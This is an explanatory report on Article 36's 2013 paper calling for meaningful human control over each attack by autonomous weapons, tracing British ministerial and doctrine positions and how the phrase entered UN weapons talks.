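# Article 36's 2013 paper on British policy and "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons

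## What was Article 36 responding to in 2013?

In April 2013, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO), proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard for the use of weapons. Its five-page paper on British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), asked the government to guarantee such control over every individual attack. "Killer robots" is the campaigners' name for fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A month before the paper appeared, a defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In 2011, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine paper which said that it could be legal for an aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensor data, without human approval.

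### Drones and autonomous weapons

In 2013 British forces in Afghanistan were flying the Reaper, an armed drone made by the American company General Atomics and flown remotely by a crew. In a Commons answer of November 2012, which Article 36 quotes, the government explained that the aircraft's weapons could be used only on the crew's command, and that the crew followed the same rules of engagement as pilots of manned combat aircraft. By 22 October 2012 British crews had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs from Reapers.

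An autonomous weapon operates without that last command. Richard Moyes, one of Article 36's two founders, described the mechanism to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A commander activates the weapon in some area, and when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, the weapon applies force. The commander has chosen the area, but the sensors determine exactly where and when the strike falls. A missile defence system, for example, monitors a stretch of sky and responds when a radar signature fits its program.

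Systems of that kind were decades old by 2013. The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles, on a ship in 1980. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) classed Phalanx as a precursor and reserved the term "fully autonomous weapon" for something that did not yet exist, but that some military and robotics experts expected within 20 to 30 years. Both the technology and the usage have since changed. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term "autonomous weapons" for those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, and says they are already a reality.

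Human Rights Watch also sorted robotic weapons by the role of the human operator. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it needs no human input. The line between the last two categories is unclear, because supervision can be minimal. One example Human Rights Watch gave was C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It cited the robotic warfare specialist Peter W. Singer, who said that the operator has about half a second to overrule the machine and that few operators are willing to try. Human Rights Watch therefore counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous too.

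### Distinction and proportionality

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, whatever weapons they use. Two of its rules come up often in the debate over autonomous weapons.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave the Lords committee an example of how a machine could fail at this. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area in search of a target, home in on radar on the assumption that it belongs to an anti-aircraft installation, but the radar could be on the roof of a hospital.

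Proportionality applies even when the target is a legitimate military one. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For instance, a commander might lawfully bomb an ammunition lorry on an empty road but have to hold back when the same lorry is parked outside a crowded block of flats.

### Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

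Moyes and Thomas Nash set up Article 36 in 2011. They had worked together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs, and Nash told UNA-UK in 2014 that they could find no organisation that would let them take up any weapons issue that needed attention. Nash had been the founding coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of NGOs behind the 2008 treaty against those weapons. Moyes had managed landmine clearance in the field and then, according to openDemocracy's *Richard Moyes*, led the coalition's work on the treaty's definitions. By 2013 Nash was the director of Article 36 and Moyes its managing partner.

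The organisation is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

In March 2012 Article 36 became, by its own account in *Killer robots debate gets serious*, the first NGO to call for an international ban on autonomous weapons. It was building on the work of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey and other academics had formed in 2009. In the same article, Article 36 argued that campaigners might be unwise to tie their opposition too closely to claims about what robots will or will not be able to do. It added that they should remember that simple systems could be as troubling as sophisticated ones and were closer at hand. This tactical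 advice helps to explain the 2013 paper.

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. Its central finding was that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with international humanitarian law. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind a person's behaviour, and the report argued that a robot could not do this. Its other arguments depended less on technical forecasts. If a robot killed unlawfully, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold its commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and nobody could punish the robot. Leaders might also go to war more readily if they risked none of their own troops. In response to the argument that robots would not kill out of fear or anger, the report said that they would also lack the compassion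 that restrains soldiers. It recommended a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons before anyone had built them. Around the same time, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons.

In October 2012, several NGOs, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, met in New York and agreed to campaign together. On 22 April 2013, about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs gathered at Amnesty International's offices in London, according to a report by the campaign's coordinator (Wareham 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). Many had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told them that the most important thing was for a human always to be "meaningfully involved in or in control of" decisions to target and fire. Language close to Article 36's phrase was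 already circulating among its allies when the paper came out.

Article 36 then hosted the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April. The launch included a news conference, followed by a talking robot on Parliament Square. Article 36 released its paper the same day, along with a press statement, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). A group of NGOs also wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, asking him to clarify the government's position and to work for a treaty.

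### The forum for a treaty

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, states were not negotiating on autonomous weapons. The closest step scheduled was a report that the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns was to present to the Human Rights Council at the end of May, as the campaign noted in its launch statement (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Later in 2013, governments chose to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW deals with particular types of weapon in separate protocols, such as the one on incendiary weapons.

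The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, which differs from unanimity, as two officials of the UN's disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. States reach consensus when none of them formally objects, so a government can let a text pass while disliking parts of it and put its reservations on record. But a single objection can stop any proposal, however many states support it, and some governments therefore complain of a de facto veto. The rule can also disrupt meetings themselves. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted the role of observers.

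The campaigners of 2013 nevertheless had an encouraging precedent in the CCW. Its members had agreed a protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995, and Goose told the London conference that this proved states could ban a weapon before it had done unacceptable harm to civilians. Nash was more critical of the CCW's procedure, saying in his 2014 interview that states wanting a minimal outcome too often abused the consensus rule and that there should always be the option of a vote.

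### What ministers told Parliament

Britain would have had a say over any CCW treaty, and its government did not want one. In March 2013 Martin Caton, a member of Parliament, asked whether the Foreign Office would push for a worldwide ban on weapons that can "set and engage targets" without further human involvement once activated. Alistair Burt, a minister, replied that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate such weapons and that the government had no plans to call for a ban, though it remained committed to their "effective control".

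Ministers said more about Britain's own weapons. Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, said in a written answer on 7 March that the ministry's science and technology programme did not fund research into fully autonomous weapons. He added that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a human in the command decision-making process.

Astor gave his best-known assurance in the House of Lords on 26 March (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). Lord Harris of Haringey asked about the government's policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Astor replied that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, that nobody did, and that none were likely for many years, if at all. He said the navy did have a few defensive systems that could operate in automatic mode, with naval personnel setting the parameters. Lord West of Spithead then asked whether Britain was giving up on such systems,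 which he thought had considerable merit against missiles and torpedoes. Astor answered that an automatic system reacts to a limited number of stimuli in the same way each time, like the automatic transmission in a car, whereas a fully autonomous one would use a degree of artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions in a complex environment, and its behaviour might not be fully predictable. Regardless, he said, the operation of weapons systems "will always—always—be under human control".

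Astor did not explain what human control consisted of. His remarks on the naval systems suggest that setting the parameters in advance could be enough, at least for defence against missiles.

### What the doctrine note allowed

The other strand of British policy was Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which the Ministry of Defence issued on 30 March 2011. Such notes carry limited authority. The ministry reviews them less rigorously than formally endorsed doctrine so that they can keep pace with fast-moving subjects, as the retired RAF officer Ian Shields explained in his review, *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*. According to its preface, this note does not represent a consensus among its contributors and is meant to stimulate debate. But it came from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, whose legal team also carries out Britain's reviews of new weapons.

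The note distinguished automated from autonomous systems much as Astor did later, and it set a very high threshold for autonomy. It defined an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules, however complex, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent" and can choose its own course of action. It would in effect be self-aware, with a human level of situational understanding, and no unmanned aircraft in service or development met that standard. A weapon that found and attacked its own targets by following a program could therefore be fully autonomous under the campaigners' definition but only automated under the ministry's.

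The passage that caught Article 36's attention comes under the heading of increasing automation, and it proceeds in stages. First the ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area in search of a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorises an attack, believing on the available information that it meets the requirements of IHL and the rules of engagement, the case is no different from that of a manned aircraft. From there, the ministry reasoned, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors or shared information, "without recourse to higher, human authority". This would be "entirely legal" on two conditions:

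- someone could show that the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of IHL, which the note lists as military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality;
- the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

The next paragraph of the note is much more cautious. The ministry wrote that such operations would in practice be a considerable technological challenge, and that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. Proportionality and distinction would be particularly difficult, because both are likely to involve ambiguities that call for sophisticated judgement. A machine would probably need artificial intelligence to handle them, and most estimates at the time put that five to fifteen years away. Until then, apart from some niche tasks, humans would probably still have to intervene at key stages of any mission that involved releasing weapons.

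The ministry thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" in uncluttered settings with easily distinguished targets. It also regarded Phalanx and C-RAM, which were already in use in Afghanistan, as lawful in automatic mode. It reasoned that incoming fire leaves no time for a human to respond, and that the damage C-RAM prevents justifies the collateral damage it might be expected to cause.

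According to the note, legal responsibility stays with the last person to issue the command authorising an activity. The ministry conceded that this assumes the system will keep behaving predictably after the command, and that the assumption weakens as missions grow longer and more complex. The person responsible for a long mission in a complex setting would have to supervise it to some extent throughout.

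In the note, the ministry also stated as policy that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that leave humans out of the command and control of weapons, although it was looking to increase automation where this would make systems more effective. Human Rights Watch had quoted the first half of that sentence in *Losing Humanity*, called such statements laudable, and pointed out that the policy could still change as the technology evolved. A few minutes before he said "always" in the Lords in March 2013, Astor used almost the same wording as the note, including "currently".

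## What did the paper argue, and what did it mean by "meaningful human control"?

Article 36 welcomed Lord Astor's promise that British weapons would always be under human control, and asked what it meant. After comparing the promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine note, Article 36 concluded that British policy needed much more detail to avoid being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless".

The web version of Article 36's paper is dated 19 April 2013, four days before its public release at the campaign's launch. Staff probably set up the page on the earlier date.

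### The case against British policy

Article 36 read Astor's promise as permanently ruling out fully autonomous weapons. The doctrine note, however, allowed for attacks that no human had approved. The two positions are technically compatible, because a government can think something lawful and still promise not to do it. But the promise is then only a policy, which a later minister can change.

Article 36 also called the ministry's conception of IHL "rather naïve". The ministry had described proportionality and distinction as problems that are hard for a machine to solve, which Article 36 thought implied that they have definite solutions that better software might eventually find.

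The paper's most practical complaint concerned weapons already in service. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns and "sensor-fuzed" munitions attack whatever matches a set of indicators, such as a radar or heat signature. Article 36 said these weapons are usually defended as lawful on the grounds that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where it operates or for how long. The doctrine note gave no guidance on how to set the indicators and the limits of place and time so that together they would keep an attack under control. Ministers had said only that such systems would be used strictly in line with international law. Article 36 feared a "slippery slope". For example, the ministry could accept a slightly broader target profile in one programme and a slightly larger search area in the next, without ever reaching a limit set by its own policy.

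### Does proportionality require a human?

In its eighth footnote, Article 36 explained why it thought software could not simply take over legal judgement. Nobody can say exactly when civilian harm outweighs military advantage, and lawyers and states disagree about which factors count and what to do when information is missing. Article 36 inferred that the decision is a moral one, and that the law currently leaves it to individual people.

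Article 36 then argued that people develop the law of war by arguing over its terms, acting within it and reacting to what others do. The rules bind because people repeatedly choose to comply with them, and this, in its view, is the basis of customary law. But choosing to comply has value only if one could have chosen otherwise. Soldiers can break the law, and some do, whereas hardly anyone would argue for deploying a machine that was free to commit war crimes. So a machine's compliance, however reliable, could not sustain the law in the way a soldier's does.

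This argument is attractive partly because, unlike Human Rights Watch's central claim in *Losing Humanity*, it does not depend on a forecast of how well machines will perform. It would apply equally to a machine that made excellent judgements.

The footnote's argument has weak points. Even if proportionality has no precise tipping point, a machine would not necessarily get it wrong, since it could in principle stay within the range that reasonable commanders would accept. It is also unclear whose choices matter. International lawyers usually trace customary law to the practice of states and their belief that the law requires it. A state that fields an autonomous weapon can still choose to obey or break the law, and so can the commander who launches it. Article 36 needed to show that someone must make this choice in each attack, and the footnote does not quite show that.

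The best counterargument is that the law can judge attacks by their results, whoever or whatever makes the decision. The ministry came close to this position in the conditions it set for an attack without human approval. On this view, civilians are owed the same protection whether a person or a program decides to fire, and if programs killed fewer civilians, more would die if a human decision were required. In a letter that appears in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood suggested that more autonomous technology could make weapons more precise and so reduce civilian casualties.

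This is a strong moral argument, but it does not fit the legal rule very well. Proportionality concerns the harm and advantage that an attacker *expected*, so the actual outcome does not determine whether an attack was lawful. Someone must therefore have formed an expectation. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that the commander did so when launching the weapon. Whether that is credible depends on how much the commander knew about where, when and what it would strike.

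### The three requirements

Article 36's proposal addresses exactly that. It listed three requirements for meaningful human control over an attack:

- Information: the operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that context.
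- Action: a human operator must initiate the attack by a positive action.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcomes.

Article 36 argued that setting the parameters of a mission is not enough to give a human meaningful control. It pointed out that nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon operating without some parameters set by a human. If setting them counted as control, a promise of human control would not rule out any such weapon. In its press release of 23 April, Article 36 similarly argued that a person who orders a weapon's deployment does not have meaningful control if the weapon can then select and attack individual targets on its own.

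This is also why Article 36 called for human control over each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, such as the vehicles in a convoy. But control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that "require specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". For example, a commander who approves a day's operations in the morning cannot have considered an ammunition lorry that parks outside a block of flats that afternoon.

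Article 36 did not offer this as a finished definition. It wrote that the requirements "include, but are not necessarily limited to" the three listed, and the paper does not define "meaningful." Article 36 also left open how much information is "adequate" and how to tell where one attack ends and the next begins. It wrote that a robust definition should be the central focus of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

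### Applying the test to four weapons

Article 36's paper mentioned the Reaper drone, the Phalanx anti-missile gun and the SMArt 155 artillery shell but did not apply its three requirements to any of them, so the verdicts below are this report's and not Article 36's. The fourth case is an aircraft like the one in the doctrine note, which searches a wide area for hours and fires without human approval.

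| Weapon | What the human knows | What the human does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | The specific target and its surroundings | Commands each weapon release | Passes if the information is good enough |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | What will trigger the gun, and the situation around the ship | Switches on automatic mode and supervises | Probably passes on the open sea |
| SMArt 155 | What will trigger the sensors, and the patch of ground below | Fires the shell | Depends on how much the crew knows about that patch |
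| Aircraft searching for hours | The type of target and the limits of the area | Launches the aircraft | Fails |

The Reaper is the easiest case because its crew chooses a target and commands each release. But to meet the information requirement, the crew and planners would still have to understand the longer-term effects of a strike, such as the loss of a neighbourhood's water supply. A crew acting on poor intelligence could fail the test even though people made every decision. Article 36 was in effect proposing a standard for all attacks, including those without autonomous weapons.

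Phalanx is a harder case. When the campaign launched, a Ministry of Defence spokesperson told the media that "a human operator oversees the entire engagement", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, but overseeing an engagement is not the same as initiating it. Switching on automatic mode could count as the positive action if the defence against one salvo of missiles is a single attack with several target objects, but if each missile is a separate attack, the operator initiates none of them. The first reading seems reasonable on the open sea, where there is little context to consider when a missile is incoming, but much less so near a busy airport. Richard Moyes of Article 36 appears to share this reading, since his evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) described missile defence of this kind as effectively controlled.

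SMArt 155 is a German shell that releases two submunitions, each of which scans the ground as it descends and fires at any armoured vehicle it detects. The gun crew takes a positive action, and the search is brief and covers a small area. But the crew does not pick the vehicle. It knows what sort of object will trigger the sensors, and cannot know why a particular object triggered them. That may be adequate if an observer has just seen a column of tanks there and no civilians, but hardly so if the crew is firing at a wood because there might be tanks in it.

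The searching aircraft fails mainly because the commander's information about civilians in the area is out of date after several hours, and each strike needs the fresh consideration that Article 36 described. The result depends on how the armed forces use the aircraft as well as on what it can do. If it reported each target and waited for a supervisor to assess and approve the strike, it could pass as easily as the Reaper.

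The 2013 paper sets no dividing line between a brief search of a small area and a long search of a wide one. Loitering munitions fall between these two cases. Moyes told the Lords committee that the Harop, an Israeli model, was on the boundary of what Article 36 would accept, because users become less able to predict a weapon's behaviour as its area, duration and target profiles expand. Such a munition destroys itself in its only strike, so counting attacks does not help in judging whether it is acceptable. That judgement depends on what the user knows when the munition strikes.

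Accountability differs least across the four cases, because in each a state could name the officer who fired or launched the weapon. Article 36 asked for accountability for *outcomes*, which goes further than criminal law usually does. A commander who decides reasonably on the available information is not normally guilty of a crime if the attack goes wrong. Article 36 did not specify whether it meant criminal, disciplinary or political accountability.

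### The demands on Britain

Article 36 wanted the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and to explain what that involved. It also wanted the government to strengthen its commitment not to develop weapons that could attack without such control, and to recognise the need for a treaty.

Article 36 demanded an explanation because outsiders had little means of checking the government's promise. Britain reviewed the legality of new weapons but did not publish the reviews, and its rules of engagement were confidential. The government had not agreed, when asked, to tell Parliament before it deployed any autonomous weapon. Article 36 added that if reviewers had to find human involvement before approving a weapon, they must have some definition of it, which the government should be able to produce. It also wanted ministers to tell arms companies not to develop fully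 autonomous weapons. BAE Systems was then developing two drones, Mantis and Taranis, as part of a move towards greater autonomy in flight and operation.

Article 36 argued that if the government thought existing law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If the government thought existing law allowed them, Article 36 saw that as a further reason to write a prohibition and a requirement for meaningful human control into law.

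This argument works well against a government that wants human control to be permanent. Such a government would give up nothing by signing a ban, and Article 36 expected the stigma of a ban to discourage even states that stayed outside it. But a government that wants to keep its options open can resist the argument. It can regard the weapons as lawful and potentially useful, and so see no gap to close. Or it can hold, as Ellwood did in 2016, that the law is already adequate and that new rules might undermine IHL by making it seem insufficient.

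### The British reply

The government gave its fullest early answer in a Commons debate on 17 June 2013, which the Labour MP Nia Griffith had secured. According to Hansard (2013), the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt accepted her definition of the weapons, which was essentially the campaigners' own, and repeated that Britain had none and did not intend to develop any. Another Labour MP, Paul Flynn, asked how they differed from a naval weapon that works automatically once someone has set its parameters. Burt replied that setting the parameters "is the human element". Article 36 had said two months earlier that setting the parameters was not enough. Burt's answer also fitted badly with the definition he had just accepted, since a ship's missile defence selects and engages targets by itself.

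On how much control the government considered sufficient, Burt promised only "an appropriate level of command authority and control". He was firmer about the law, saying that robots "will not" be able to meet the requirements of IHL and that existing law should prevent their development. But he also said that existing law was robust enough to *regulate* their development and use. Article 36 welcomed the stronger statement and asked the government to clarify which it meant. Burt refused a national moratorium and reserved the right to develop and use technology as it evolved. He later repeated much of this in a letter. Article 36's response, *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*, argued again that the government's weapons reviewers must be working with some definition of sufficient human control, and said the organisation would press for publication.

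In his 2016 letter, Ellwood explained that Britain did not use "meaningful human control" in its policy or doctrine, mainly because what counts as meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". The official line had shifted by 8 December 2017, when the Ministry of Defence (2017) wrote to Moyes and UNA-UK that Britain's "consistent view" had been that the UN talks should work towards definitions of autonomous weapons and of "Meaningful Human Control". The ministry still defined the weapons as systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and still considered existing law sufficient. It reasoned that such weapons could not satisfy the rules of proportionality and distinction, and were therefore very likely to be illegal already. The doctrine note had been more permissive, but there the ministry was imagining a system that could assess proportionality and distinction properly.

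The ministry adopted its current formula on 15 June 2022, in the policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the ministry's decision to drop the language about higher-level intent, which had directed attention to machines that might never exist. But they complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy did not mention limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation, or the user's understanding of its target profiles. These omissions are close to the gaps that Article 36 had found in the doctrine note nine years earlier.

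The change brought Britain closer to Article 36 in one respect, because the government now defined fully autonomous weapons by the human role rather than the machine's intelligence. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it described them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. However, in one parliamentary answer the Ministry of Defence promised "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle", from development to deployment. Involvement in designing and testing a weapon would count towards that, whereas Article 36 wanted a human to consider and initiate each attack.

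Ministers upheld the 2022 policy in early 2026. In February the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that responsibility for using force "cannot be delegated to machines" (Ministry of Defence, 2026), and in April he ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Hansard). But by the start of June ministers were re-examining the constraint, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials wanted human involvement in choosing targets to be optional, and the armed forces minister, Al Carns, indicated that machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances.

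In *The Defence Investment Plan* of 30 June 2026, the UK government committed more than £5 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, including up to 24 armed autonomous drones to operate alongside Apache helicopters. In the plan's chapter on AI, the government did not change the 2022 rule but promised new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI.

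## How did the phrase enter the UN talks, and why did some resist it?

In May 2014, thirteen months after Article 36 released its paper, 86 governments met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for the first multilateral meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. They came closer to agreeing on "meaningful human control" than on anything else. In 2019 the convention's members adopted guiding principles that did not include the phrase.

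### Who coined it?

Article 36 used the phrase on the first page of its April 2013 paper, without quotation marks, to describe the legal obligation it wanted, and did not present it as new. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) named Article 36 as the source of the term in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), citing the April paper. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper by Horowitz and Scharre for an American think tank, also traced the first use to Article 36. In 2016, Article 36 itself claimed to have coined the phrase. The researcher Heather Roff, who began working on the concept with Richard Moyes in 2014, credited him personally in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*.

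Not all of these sources are independent, since Roff was a collaborator and UNIDIR had consulted Moyes. But Horowitz and Scharre were critical of how people used the phrase and had no stake in who got the credit. None of the four accounts mentions an earlier use. Gizmodo credited a memorandum that Article 36 wrote for UN delegates later in 2013, but that was about seven months too late to be the phrase's origin.

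The idea of human control was older than Article 36's paper. As UNIDIR pointed out, a group of experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had warned in 2010 of "the loss of human control" over lethal force, and the US directive of 2012 also used the words "human control". Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and applied the whole phrase to individual attacks.

### Into the CCW

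Governments first debated autonomous weapons together on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted 20 states that responded. Several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the subject.

For the CCW's annual meeting that November, Article 36 wrote delegates a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), asking what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. It reasoned that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting to an operator. But it argued that having a person in the loop did not guarantee control if that person "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on". Article 36 asked states to start by explaining how they controlled the weapons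 they already had. It gave the example of sensor-fused munitions, which might mistake the heat of a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for that of an armoured vehicle.

On 14 November, Article 36 (2013) urged the meeting to focus on defining the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2013) told delegates that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". The next day the CCW's members agreed by consensus to hold an informal meeting of experts.

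At that meeting, in May 2014, Norway described autonomous weapons as systems that would search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control". Wareham listed ten governments that had stressed the importance of such control: Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. She wrote that only India and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse the idea. The French chair reported that many speakers thought the idea could be useful and that others wanted to study it further.

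Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and her list was probably generous. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* credited only Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland with strong statements on control over individual attacks. France called the concept "too vague" a year later, and by 2016 Britain was explaining why it did not use the phrase in its own policy.

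In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) counted 18 states that expressed interest in the phrase at the second meeting of experts in April 2015, although her list names 19. Morley (2015), writing from outside the campaign in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, likewise found widespread agreement that controlling these weapons was important, but no consensus on how to do it. By the third meeting, in April 2016, more than 30 states had addressed human control in their CCW statements, Gizmodo reported. They usually called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. The same three adjectives appear in the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), which noted broad agreement that states must retain human control, but less clarity beyond that.

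### Why did it spread?

The phrase let delegates make progress without defining an autonomous weapon. Most delegations in 2014, including France, thought it was too early for a definition, which would have required them to predict what machines would be able to do. They could discuss what people must do without that prediction and without much technical knowledge, which UNIDIR counted among the concept's advantages. Article 36 also thought that human control concerned every state, whereas only a few might ever own the most advanced weapons.

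States could also adopt the phrase without agreeing on a ban. Horowitz and Scharre distinguished two readings of it. In the first, meaningful human control is a principle of weapon design and use that helps armed forces comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate legal requirement, so a weapon without it would be unlawful even if it could comply with every existing rule. A government that opposed new law could accept the first reading, while a supporter of a ban could insist on the second.

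This flexibility was partly deliberate. According to Roff's later account, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" for bringing states to the table to discuss a ban. The campaign was open about this aim in 2015, when Wareham wrote that requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting fully autonomous weapons were positive and negative versions of the same obligation. Governments that did not want a ban therefore had good reason to be careful with the phrase, whatever they thought of its wording.

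UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that, as the phrase spread, people were often leaving out "over individual attacks" and that it was no longer clear what humans were supposed to control. This weakened the proposal considerably. An army could claim meaningful control over a weapon *system* because it had tested the system thoroughly and trained the operators well, then send it out for a day of strikes that nobody had considered one by one.

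### What Article 36 put into the phrase in 2016

Moyes prepared a paper for the third meeting of experts, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, and wrote another with Roff, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Both start from the premises that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. "Meaningful" refers to the threshold of control that the second premise implies.

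To show what would meet that threshold, Article 36 proposed four key elements:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and that its users can understand;
- accurate information for users about what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and where it will operate;
- a human decision to act while that information is still current, with some means of stepping in later if necessary;
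- accountability, both for the commander and for the people who produce and maintain the technology.

The main additions to the three requirements of 2013 are the demands on the technology itself and the possibility of intervening after launch. Moyes also qualified the rule that a wider or longer search means less control. It holds when the environments are equally complex, but a commander may understand a large stretch of empty sea better than a small piece of land.

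Moyes's legal argument was stronger than the one in the 2013 footnote, which did not make clear why a person must make a new choice in each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", such as verifying the target and cancelling the attack in certain circumstances. These people are humans, and they owe the duties for each attack. Moyes concluded that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

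He worried that autonomy would tempt states to stretch the concept of an attack. If a commander could treat a whole operation as one attack, it might seem lawful on its expected overall results even though some strikes within it would be unlawful on their own. Roff and Moyes therefore insisted on human control at the tactical level, the lowest level of military planning, so orders for a campaign would not count as control over each attack in it.

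The law does not specify how large an attack can be, which weakens this argument. Moyes acknowledged this with the example of a group of fighting vehicles. A commander can reasonably treat them as one objective when they are close together in a known area. If they are scattered over more and more ground, the commander eventually understands too little to make a legal judgement, but neither existing law nor the four elements specify when that happens. Moyes wanted states to settle that question.

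### The charge of vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or lead to bad policy if states wrote it into international agreements. They also thought a definition would fail if it ruled out weapons that armed forces already used without controversy.

By that test, Horowitz and Scharre rejected the standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014. The committee wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a rock can't be called back once thrown. They preferred Article 36's more modest demand for "adequate" information.

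They then looked at how people control weapons in practice. A fighter pilot may have seconds to fire at an aircraft that only the sensors can see. At least 30 countries have automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or planes, which a person switches on and supervises without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre regarded the humans in these cases as being in control, and concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

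- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

This is close to Article 36's view, except that Horowitz and Scharre did not require a new decision for each attack. Under their definition, a commander might launch an aircraft to search a wide area for hours, as long as the information available at launch was enough to ensure that its strikes would be lawful. That condition would be hard to meet over a city, but perhaps not over an open desert.

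The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof also started from military practice in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that many people share control over a modern air strike, including those who plan it long before the pilot takes off. A debate about the last person to press a button can therefore leave out the important decisions.

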